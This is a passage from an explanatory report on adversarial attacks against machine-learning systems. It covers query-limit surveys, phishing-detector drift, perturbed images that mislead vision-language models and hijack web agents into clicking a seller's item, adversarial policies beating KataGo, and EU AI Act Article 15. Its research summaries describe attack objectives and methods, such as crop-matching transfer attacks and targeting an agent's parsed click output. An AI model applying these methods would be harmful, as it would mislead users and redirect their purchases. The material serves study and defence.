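Whether an attacker can use a published method depends on what access companies give to their models. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, and reported the results in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). Only 4.1% described a system in which outsiders had both the model and the ability to submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The share was 34.6% for systems in which outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they had the model.

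They also asked how many queries an outsider could make:

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with 11 published black-box attacks. Eight of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range in which few companies set a limit, and only two needed fewer than 100. Most of the attacks would therefore fail against a system with a strict query limit, but could run in full against the 15.6% of companies that set none. Those companies could add a limit fairly easily, though an attacker with many accounts might get round it.

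The respondents came mainly from Europe and North America, and only 13.7% of their companies were in cybersecurity. They reported only the access they knew about, so the true exposure may be higher. Knowledge of AI security was not measurably related to how much access a company gave, which suggests that companies set access for business reasons and not in response to the threat of evasion.

Earlier surveys had found little concern about evasion. In one from 2020 that Apruzzese and colleagues cite, most participants from 28 companies didn't know how to respond to attacks on machine learning and worried mainly about poisoning. Low concern is weak evidence of low risk if companies can't tell when an attack happens. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers clustered around 50 and carried too little information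 to use.

### Attack or drift

A detector's logs record inputs, scores and decisions, but not why an input looks the way it does. Suppose a phishing detector gives an uncertain score to a page with an unfamiliar version of a bank's logo. Three different causes could produce the same score. The bank may have changed its logo and the phisher copied the new one, which is drift, meaning distribution shift that builds up over time. The phisher may just have saved a poor copy of the old logo, which is an accident. Or the phisher may have altered the old logo to confuse the detector, and only this is an evasion attack.

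Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, even for their 100 suspicious pages, and that they could be certain only by asking the attacker. In a poster about the same work, they attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers couldn't have predicted.

Attacks are harder to pick out because they are rare. Suppose that 2% of the 9,174 uncertain pages, or about 183, were deliberate evasions, and that a forensic test, apparently more accurate than any that exists, could detect 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the other pages. It would find about 165 evasions and raise about 450 false alarms, so nearly three out of four flagged pages would not be deliberate evasions, though they might still be phishing pages.

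A series of inputs can reveal more than a single one. If one account submits 50 nearly identical files with steadily falling scores, someone is probably searching for a way past the detector. Drift tends to affect many unrelated senders at about the same time, for example after a company redesigns its website. But an attacker can avoid leaving such a series by searching on a surrogate model and sending only the finished file. A popular phishing kit can also spread one person's trick to hundreds of unrelated sites, where it looks like drift.

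Missed attacks distort the record further, because a company usually learns a page's correct label only if an analyst reviews it or a victim complains. Pages that the detector confidently accepts get no review, so the most successful attacks are the least likely to become training data or incident reports. Reviewing a small random sample of accepted pages would give a fairer estimate of the total error rate. But finding a rare attack would take a very large sample, and analysts would still have to judge whether each error was deliberate.

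Many repairs are the same whether a detector failed because of a redesigned website or crude evasion. For example, adding pages with new, blurred and cropped logos to the training data should help with both. The cause matters more after the repair, because a phisher may respond to it straight away.

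## Models that read images and answer questions

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words, as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do when a user uploads a photograph, whereas the models in Gmail's scanner and in phishing detectors choose from a fixed list of classes. An altered image can make a vision-language model describe a scene the image doesn't show, and a program that acts on the answer may then click the wrong button. These models also miscount objects and misread charts when nobody is attacking them, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of an attack.

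### How an image becomes part of a sentence

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the square shows and how it fits the rest of the picture. A second part, the projector, converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the image vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and the question $q$ as one sequence and calculates

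$$P(w \mid v_1, \dots, v_n, q)$$

for every token $w$, a token being a word or part of a word. It writes one token, adds it to the sequence and calculates again.

The language model receives vectors computed from the image, not the pixels themselves. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that its vectors resemble those of a street market, the language model will describe a market, which is a reasonable answer to its input. It will probably also answer later questions about the dog incorrectly. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate how each pixel affects the score of any word, as with a classifier.

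The encoder therefore matters more than the language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared versions of the open model LLaVA that shared a language model but had different encoders. Images altered to attack one version often worked on versions with closely related encoders, but rarely on versions with unrelated ones.

### A red light and the word "go"

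NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, published in January 2026, demonstrates the attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google. The researchers gave it a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", and it answered "stop". They then assumed an attacker who had the whole model and knew the question, but could change only the image. The attack solves

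$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; z_{\text{go}}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{stop}}(x+\delta),$$

where $z$ is the model's raw score for a token and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. The attacker may alter every pixel, but projected gradient descent keeps the changes small.

After four steps, "stop" still scored higher than "go", 13.1 to 11.8. After eight, "go" led 13.3 to 9.1, and after 20 it led 13.7 to 5.6, which made it about 3,400 times as probable as "stop". Most of the change came from the falling score for "stop".

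The researchers then replaced "go" with "eject" in the objective, and the model answered "eject". A classifier whose only classes were "stop" and "go" could not have given that answer. A developer who wrote a program to handle those two answers may not have planned for a third, so NVIDIA advises developers to check the model's output before anything acts on it.

In another version, the attacker could alter only a white square in the picture, which represented a sticker. The pixels inside the square could take any value, so the patch was visible. NVIDIA considers it unlikely to work as a real sticker, because it has to be in exactly the right place and work despite shadows and camera noise. An attacker could make it more robust by averaging over many simulated views, as with patches for road signs. A banner advertisement in a screenshot avoids most of these problems, because the model receives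 the attacker's pixels without a camera having to photograph them.

The demonstration used a single picture, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Other researchers have tested patches more widely in simulators. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) found that patches caused errors lasting many frames in all three driving models tested. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang et al.), a small colourful patch in a robot's view cut its success at simulated tasks by up to 100%.

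### Transfer to closed commercial models

Outsiders don't have the parameters of GPT, Claude or Gemini, so they build the attack on surrogates. The usual surrogates are freely available versions of CLIP, the model trained on images and captions. The attacker picks a source picture $x$ and a target picture $x_{\text{tar}}$, then alters the source until $M$ surrogate encoders give the two pictures similar vectors:

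$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{\text{tar}})\big).$$

Here $f_m$ is an encoder, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The limit of 16 brightness levels is twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The formula doesn't include a question or a language model, so one altered image can mislead a model about many different questions.

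Early versions rarely fooled commercial models, which sometimes described the altered pictures as "blurry" or "abstract". *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which greatly improved the results by matching a different random crop of the source picture to the target at each step. This built up recognisable details of the target inside the source picture.

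Three groups have since refined this attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the gradients from ten crops at each step and added extra pictures similar to the target. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched several of the encoder's late layers instead of only its final output. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) matched parts of the two pictures with each other and varied brightness and colour during the search.

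All four groups measured success in much the same way. The commercial model describes the altered picture and the target picture, and another language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The groups set different pass marks:

| Study | Surrogates | Image pairs | Pass mark | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3 CLIP encoders | 100 | above 0.3 | GPT-4o 95%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 78%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29% |
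| Zhao and colleagues | 4 CLIP encoders | 100 | above 0.3 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 97%, GPT-6.1 Sol 61%, GPT-6 Astra 60% |
| Nie and colleagues | 3 CLIP encoders | 1,000 | above 0.5 | Grok 4.3 86%, Claude 4.6 82%, Gemini 3.1 81%, GPT-5.4 77% |
| Jia and colleagues | 3 CLIP encoders and 2 other models | 1,000 | at least 0.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash 81%, Claude Opus 5 76%, GPT-5.6 Sol 61% |

A similarity of 0.3 is a fairly loose standard. Zhao and colleagues also counted how often a description contained every keyword that people had chosen for the target picture, which was 48% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20% with GPT-6 Astra. The descriptions often gave the target's general subject but left out some of its details.

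The rates are also less precise than they look. With 100 pairs, a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points. Zhao and colleagues report rates from 58% to 76% for GPT-6 Luna in different parts of their paper, apparently with the same settings. Jia and colleagues reached 85.5% on 100 pairs but 75.0% on 1,000 pairs with the same six commercial models. They chose the attack's settings using those models' results on 100 pairs, so the attack didn't rely on surrogates alone.

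### Whether newer and larger models resist better

Researchers have run M-Attack on old and new models with the same limit and pass mark, which allows a rough comparison over time. Its success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two studies used different models to judge similarity, but that probably doesn't explain changes this large. The encoders in these products are secret, so outsiders can only guess at the reason. A newer encoder might happen to resemble CLIP more or less than the old one did.

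Jia and colleagues' results are mixed too. Their attack worked on 67% to 70% of pictures with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and on 56% to 61% with three versions of GPT-5.6. With Google's Flash models, the success rate rose from 78% on Gemini 3.5 to 81% on Gemini 3.7.

Better attacks have also regained much of the lost success rate. Zhao and colleagues raised M-Attack's success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 40% to 60%, and to 73% when they added two surrogate models of other kinds. When changes were limited to a fainter 4/255, however, no attack in the study succeeded on the GPT-6 models more than 20% of the time.

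Enlarging the language model doesn't help much if the vectors it receives are already wrong. In the clearest comparison of model sizes, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded on 82.1% of pictures with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, and on 82.3% with the 72-billion-parameter version.

Longer reasoning has the same limitation. Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 64% of the time on GPT-5.5 without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI's o3, which can examine an image as part of its reasoning, sometimes detected suspicious marks in Zhao and colleagues' pictures but still described the attacker's target 98% of the time.

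### Agents that click on what they see

A web agent is a program that uses a vision-language model to shop or make bookings for someone. It takes a screenshot, labels the items it could click and prompts the model for the next action. The model writes something like "click 3", often with an explanation, and ordinary code extracts the command and carries it out.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what a dishonest seller could do by altering one product photo. The seller can't change the rest of the page, and doesn't know where the photo will appear or which label it will get. The researchers therefore optimised each photo over many rearranged pages. They also analysed the agent's code to find which words in the model's answer it used, and targeted only those. This cut the average length of the text the attack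 had to produce from 88 tokens to under ten, and raised its success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

The test covered 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a practice shop, with four agent set-ups and six open models. An attack counted as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item. The 91.9% is the average over the four set-ups, and the best earlier attack reached 17.4%. On the public websites, one agent then completed the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of tasks. Han and colleagues swapped the photos inside their own browser, so no real customers saw them.

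When the item was irrelevant to the request, agents chose it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time despite the altered photo, so the attack would be hard to notice in casual testing. The attack worked less well with small pictures. On sites for home services, where thumbnails are often smaller, it succeeded 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the model.

These attackers had the parameters of the agent's model, which was an older one such as LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen2-VL. Photos built on one model worked on close relatives 81% to 94% of the time, but on models from other families only 4.5% to 23.8%. The rates for other families are far below the transfer rates for attacks on picture descriptions. One likely reason is that a description only has to resemble the target roughly, while a click requires one exact label. The results are therefore a serious warning for agents built on open models, but much weaker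 evidence about agents that run on closed ones.

The 91.9% also excludes the agents' own mistakes, because Han and colleagues included only tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack, by choosing an item other than the attacker's target. If an agent normally completes 60% of its tasks, the attack would redirect about 55% of all tasks, and many of the others would fail anyway. An earlier test of web agents, *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024), also started from tasks that agents could solve, but reported success rates both with and without an attack.

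### Mistakes without an attacker

Vision-language models are known to miscount. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, showed models pictures of simple shapes such as triangles and circles. The models counted reliably when a picture contained one kind of shape but often failed when it contained several. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) describes another cause of miscounting. Earlier researchers had found that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to answer from memorised patterns instead of from the picture. Such a model might count four legs in a picture of a five-legged dog because dogs usually have four. Newer models may count better.

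*PDA* (2026) reports that captions of attacked images contain objects that aren't there, wrong numbers of people or things, and confused relations between them. Models make all of these mistakes on ordinary photographs too, so the type of mistake isn't enough to tell whether an image was attacked.

Nie and colleagues' tests show how large a share of a model's errors can occur without an attack. Six commercial models scored an average of 60.7% on questions about unaltered photographs and 16.1% after the attack. Some of the 39.3-point shortfall on unaltered photographs may reflect differences in wording, because the test compares each answer with short answers from people. In a content moderation test, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of unaltered unsafe images and 9.1% of altered ones.

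### A control with random changes

An evaluator can separate these causes by testing every image in three versions: unaltered, with random changes, and with the attacker's changes. If $E$ is the error rate on each version, then

$$E_{\text{attack}} = E_{\text{clean}} + (E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{clean}}) + (E_{\text{attack}} - E_{\text{random}}).$$

The first term is the baseline error. The first bracket is the error that a random disturbance of that size adds, and the second is the further error from the attacker's choice of pattern.

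Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about charts and gets 200 wrong on the original images, 230 wrong with random changes and 700 wrong under attack. Someone who tested only the attacked charts would report a 70% error rate, of which 20 points are baseline error, 3 come from random disturbance and 47 come from the attack. At least 470 of the 700 errors must be on questions that the model answered correctly with random changes.

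Random noise can greatly reduce accuracy even without an attack. When Han and colleagues tested noise as a defence, adding noise of up to 16 brightness levels to every product image cut the agents' accuracy from 100% to 58.5%. A proper control for their attack would add noise only to the photo that the attacker alters, and would probably reduce accuracy less. In other cases, noise has almost no effect. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) describes altered images that make models write extremely long answers. Random noise left the answers about as long as before, so the extra length came from the specific pattern of changes in the altered images.

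The random changes have to match the attack in typical size as well as maximum size. Noise spread evenly between −16 and +16 levels has a typical size of $16/\sqrt{3} \approx 9.2$ levels. Nie and colleagues' attack had the same maximum but a typical size of about 10.9, because it pushed more values towards the limit. The evaluator can match both simply by shuffling the attacker's own changes among the pixels, which keeps every change the same size and destroys the pattern. The evaluator should shuffle them several times and also run the unaltered image more than once, since many chat models vary their answers to identical inputs.

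*VisInject* (2026) separately scores how far the answer moved from the answer to the clean image and whether the attacker's intended content appeared. Separate scores help because random noise can easily cause a wrong count, but it is very unlikely to make a model describe a dog as the particular street market an attacker chose.

This control requires the original image, which an evaluator may not have after a suspected attack on a real service. A seller who uploads an altered product photo won't supply the clean one. The evaluator could compress or filter the suspect image and check whether the answer changes, but attacks often survive this. JPEG compression lowered the success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack only from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that smooths neighbouring pixels lowered it to 60.5%. Ordinary mistakes can also appear or vanish after such edits, so a changed answer wouldn't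 prove tampering.

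## A superhuman Go program beaten by a weak player

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, yet it loses almost every game to a program that plays at about a beginner's level. Unlike the classifiers in the earlier cases, KataGo looks ahead before every move, which gives it a chance to correct a mistake in its first choice of move. It also learned the game against an opponent that was always trying to win.

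### How KataGo chooses a move

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a policy, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value, which estimates KataGo's chance of winning. If a value above 50% counts as "winning" and anything else as "losing", the network classifies positions. A lost position with a value of 99% is then a misclassified input.

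KataGo combines these outputs with a search through possible continuations. The search adds one position at a time to a tree and runs the network on it. From a position $x$ where it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move to the position $c$ with the highest

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

$\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after that move, $\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for the move, $S$ counts the positions examined from a given point onwards, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good, and the second favours likely moves that the search has hardly examined. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the worst moves for KataGo. KataGo then usually plays the move it has examined most. The number of search steps per move, called visits, measures how hard KataGo searches.

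Search corrects the network's errors only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. Suppose a move leads into a trap. If the search examines 1,000 positions after that move that the network wrongly values at 99%, and ten more, further on, where the loss is obvious and the value is 0, the move's average value is still 98%.

### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial policy, a way of playing designed to make a particular opponent blunder. The target, KataGo, had learned by self-play, using the moves of both sides in each game. The attacker instead played about a million games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

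The attacker searches too, but it uses KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies instead of assuming good play. It can therefore choose a terrible move if KataGo is likely to answer it badly. The attack required running KataGo's network on chosen positions but didn't use its parameters, so it was a black-box attack with unlimited queries.

A new network would lose every game to the full KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started it against an early, weak version. They moved it to stronger versions as it began to win, then raised KataGo's search in stages to 131,072 visits. The process took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training.

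### The dispute over scoring

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but many Go players would not accept these as wins. A game ends when both players pass. KataGo passed when it controlled most of the board but had not captured some stray enemy stones. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win. The computer rules in these games count the board as it stands, so KataGo got no points for the territory around the stray stones.

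Wang and colleagues had switched off the settings that make KataGo play in a more human way, which some observers suggested had caused it to pass early. KataGo had also trained on these rules at least as often as on any others. In 250 games under these rules, its network predicted an average win of about 135 points one move before KataGo lost by about 86.

The objection is still partly valid, since a fault that disappears under human scoring matters little to most Go players. The fault was also easy to fix. With a rule against early passing, the program beat the attacker in all 1,000 test games.

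The researchers then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It wins by capturing a large group outright, so the scoring of stray stones doesn't matter. It also beats KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

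Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at about 128 visits, so it plays well above human level in the last three rows.

### Rings of stones

The attacker starts by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

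In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker began the small group at move 20 and, from move 74, spent more than 100 moves closing in on the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that someone with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere. In such games, its estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

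The researchers also edited positions by hand. Changing the colour of a single stone could break a ring without changing who was winning or which moves were best, yet the network's evaluation changed dramatically. This is the closest Go equivalent of a small change to an image's pixels, although players can't recolour stones during a game.

The attacker plays badly against people. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. A novice on the research team also beat it. The attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which may have made it lose some games, though Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much.

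### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

The idea transferred to other programs much better than the attacker did. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the recorded games and learned to build the rings without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used rings to beat several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

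### Three defences and their new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting about 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings that he had picked by hand. By May 2023, the attacker won none of 400 games against the newest network with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against that network, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

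In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences, training new attackers against each. For the second defence, they trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

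| Defence | Earlier attacker's wins | New attacker's wins | New attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed positions, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Constructed positions, to May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
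| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

None of the defences withstood a new attacker. The last attacker used more computing power than the transformer it targeted because the transformer was trained only briefly. Even so, that training made the transformer about as strong as a top professional.

The middle rows show how quickly the advantage can shift. The attacker that had won 65% against the December network won only 3% a few months later (second row), after Wu added positions from the attacker's games to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker that made larger, oblong rings, and it won 75%. People find every kind of ring about equally easy to handle.

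The defences did make attacks harder. Two other new attackers beat the nine-round defender in 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% and 5% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a shorter account of the same work, describes the attacks on the December network as harder to execute and its defences as still incomplete. The nine-round defender also became weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo. During its training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

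One new attack, which didn't use rings, induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules forbade the usual recapture to avoid repeating an earlier position. The attack worked in 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits, but its success rate fell sharply with more search.

Later research has tried mixing the two kinds of network. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) inserted transformer layers between convolutional ones, which cut the attack's probability of success from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games that Wang's team supplied. That is a substantial improvement, but it was measured on a fixed set of games, and KataGo's own repairs had also worked well against known attacks.

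It is unknown whether the newest KataGo networks can resist a newly trained attacker, since no one appears to have published such a test on a network from after May 2024. That month, the project began releasing a larger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. The release notes for KataGo 1.16.5 describe training as still under way.

### Faults that showed up in ordinary play

Go programs also have weaknesses that show up without an attacker. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a stone far away can decide whether the group escapes. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but many programs misjudge them. KataGo's developers solved this by writing a separate ladder calculation and giving its result to the network. Another weak point was Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a very complicated corner opening in which a player needs unusual moves to avoid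 falling behind. To address it, they added a large collection of positions to the training games.

Tseng's team accidentally tested the effect of omitting the second repair when they trained their transformer without those extra positions. Ryan Li, a professional, played the Flying Dagger opening against it, gained a large early lead and won. The team asked him to avoid that opening in the next game, and he lost. Two games are little evidence, but KataGo once had the same weakness.

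Extra training positions may have worked better for the Flying Dagger than for rings because developers can list most of the important variations of one opening. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that rings differ in size, in what they enclose, in how many liberties each group has and in many other ways, which makes the number of combinations enormous. The repairs were also tested differently. Ordinary opponents played the Flying Dagger because it was a known opening, while the new attackers searched for rings that the training had missed.

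A fix that works in ordinary play may still fail under attack. KataGo's developers had given the network a count of each group's liberties, because programs sometimes failed to detect that a large group was about to be captured. But an early version of Wang's attacker beat a version of KataGo that played without search by getting it to build large groups that ran out of liberties.

### Why self-play left the fault in place

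Write $W(\pi,\sigma)$ for the chance that a player $\pi$ beats an opponent $\sigma$. Self-play raises this chance against opponents that play much like $\pi$ itself. An attacker looks for the opponent that gives

$$\min_\sigma W(\pi,\sigma),$$

which is the worst case and can be close to zero for a player that beats every ordinary opponent. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit, but actual training in a game as large as Go stops far short of that.

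KataGo rarely builds rings when it plays a copy of itself, and the copy doesn't try to make it build them. Suppose the fault loses one game in 10,000 that KataGo would otherwise have won. Repairing it would raise KataGo's win rate against its old self from 50% to 50.01%, a gain of about 0.07 points on the Elo rating scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning roughly three games in four. Training therefore barely rewards correcting such a fault, and an average measure of strength would not reveal it.

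Wu adds that what the network learned from normal fights doesn't carry over well enough to rings. He has also suggested that information passes around the ring inside the network without any sign that it has returned to its starting point, so the network counts the same liberties several times. A ring with five liberties might then look as safe as a group with fifteen.

The transformer experiment makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues built a small-board position that contained a ring and that Black was winning. The transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. They suspect self-play instead, though they haven't tested a strong program trained another way.

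The transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison both became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they grew stronger. This may be because stronger players don't make unnecessary defensive moves. In Wang's study, an early, weak version of KataGo often played such moves, much as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save a group in danger.

### Whether more search would solve it

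With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly. Wang's team tested more realistic amounts of search on ten positions from games KataGo had lost to a less trained version of the attacker. In each position, KataGo had its last chance to win. At 1,600 visits it chose a losing move in all ten, and at 500,000 it found a winning move in eight.

But an attacker trained against a version of KataGo that searches more learns to set traps further ahead. When KataGo searched lightly, its decisive mistake came about 6.4 moves before the capture on average. At 10 million visits, where each move can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, the mistake came about 8.4 moves before. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search each one with a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

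### How far a board game bears on classifiers

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier domains in which to achieve robustness, because the programs are far better than people, the attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well already means resisting an opponent. Both could be right, since the way Go programs learn may leave them vulnerable even if the game itself favours robustness.

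*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents the KataGo attack as another case of the sensitivity that image classifiers show. The failed defences support the comparison, because training on known attacks protected KataGo against those attacks but not against new ones. The attack is less like a small pixel change, because the ring covers a large part of the board in plain view. It fools KataGo because such positions are rare in its training, so the attacker is deliberately creating a distribution shift. A 2022 attack by Lan and colleagues was closer to the image experiments. They made KataGo play badly when it searched little by adding two moves to a position, but a real opponent can't place KataGo's stones for it.

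The Go attacker also had an exact copy of its target to practise against for a million games, with no limit on queries and no risk of a ban. Anyone attacking a published model, such as the file-type model in Gmail's scanner, has a similar advantage. A spammer on Facebook lacks this advantage, but Pelrine's wins on KGS show that practising against a public copy can be enough to beat a version someone else runs.

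## Article 15 of the EU AI Act: a law that separates errors from attacks

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. One paragraph deals with errors and another with attacks, although a carmaker may be unable to tell whether a camera misread a sign because of dirt or because someone put tape on it. The article applies only to "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for listed uses such as biometrics, hiring and border control. A Go program or an ordinary spam filter is not covered. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name.

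### The wording of the two paragraphs

Paragraph 1 of *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Roughly speaking, paragraph 4 then covers ordinary risk and paragraph 5 covers adversarial risk. Under paragraph 4, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, for example by having backups. Under paragraph 5, they must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including "adversarial examples or model evasion".

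It is hard to tell whether the duty on errors or the duty on attacks is stricter. An earlier draft, quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), required systems to be resilient to errors. Lawmakers later changed this to "as resilient as possible" but did not add "as possible" for attacks, which makes the duty on attacks look stricter. But a court could also read the phrase as requiring everything feasible, which would make the duty on errors stricter, since measures against attacks need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

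The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may leave a gap. A job applicant who hides favourable words in a CV to get past a hiring filter is using the same method as a spammer who adds good words to an email. But the applicant is allowed to submit a CV, so may not count as an unauthorised third party. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets the duty as covering deliberate attempts by users as well as third parties, which fits the rule's purpose but goes beyond its wording.

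### What applies in December 2026

Article 15 doesn't yet bind anyone. It was due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

| System | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as biometrics and hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
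| Safety components of products such as medical devices and toys | From 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of cars, aircraft, trains and machinery | Not directly |
| High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

Cars are in the third row because the Act relies on vehicle law to incorporate its AI requirements, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 2 August 2028 for incorporating them into machinery law. For the other product laws in that group, its preamble gives no date, only "in due course".

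Since August 2025, related rules in the Act have required providers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to test them against attacks and protect them. These rules could cover some commercial models that read images, but they concern large-scale risks, not every wrong answer about a photograph.

### Standards that don't exist yet

Article 15 contains no test procedure or pass mark. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

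The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard and were still developing the rest. That standard covers quality management and, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes, gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, not Article 15.

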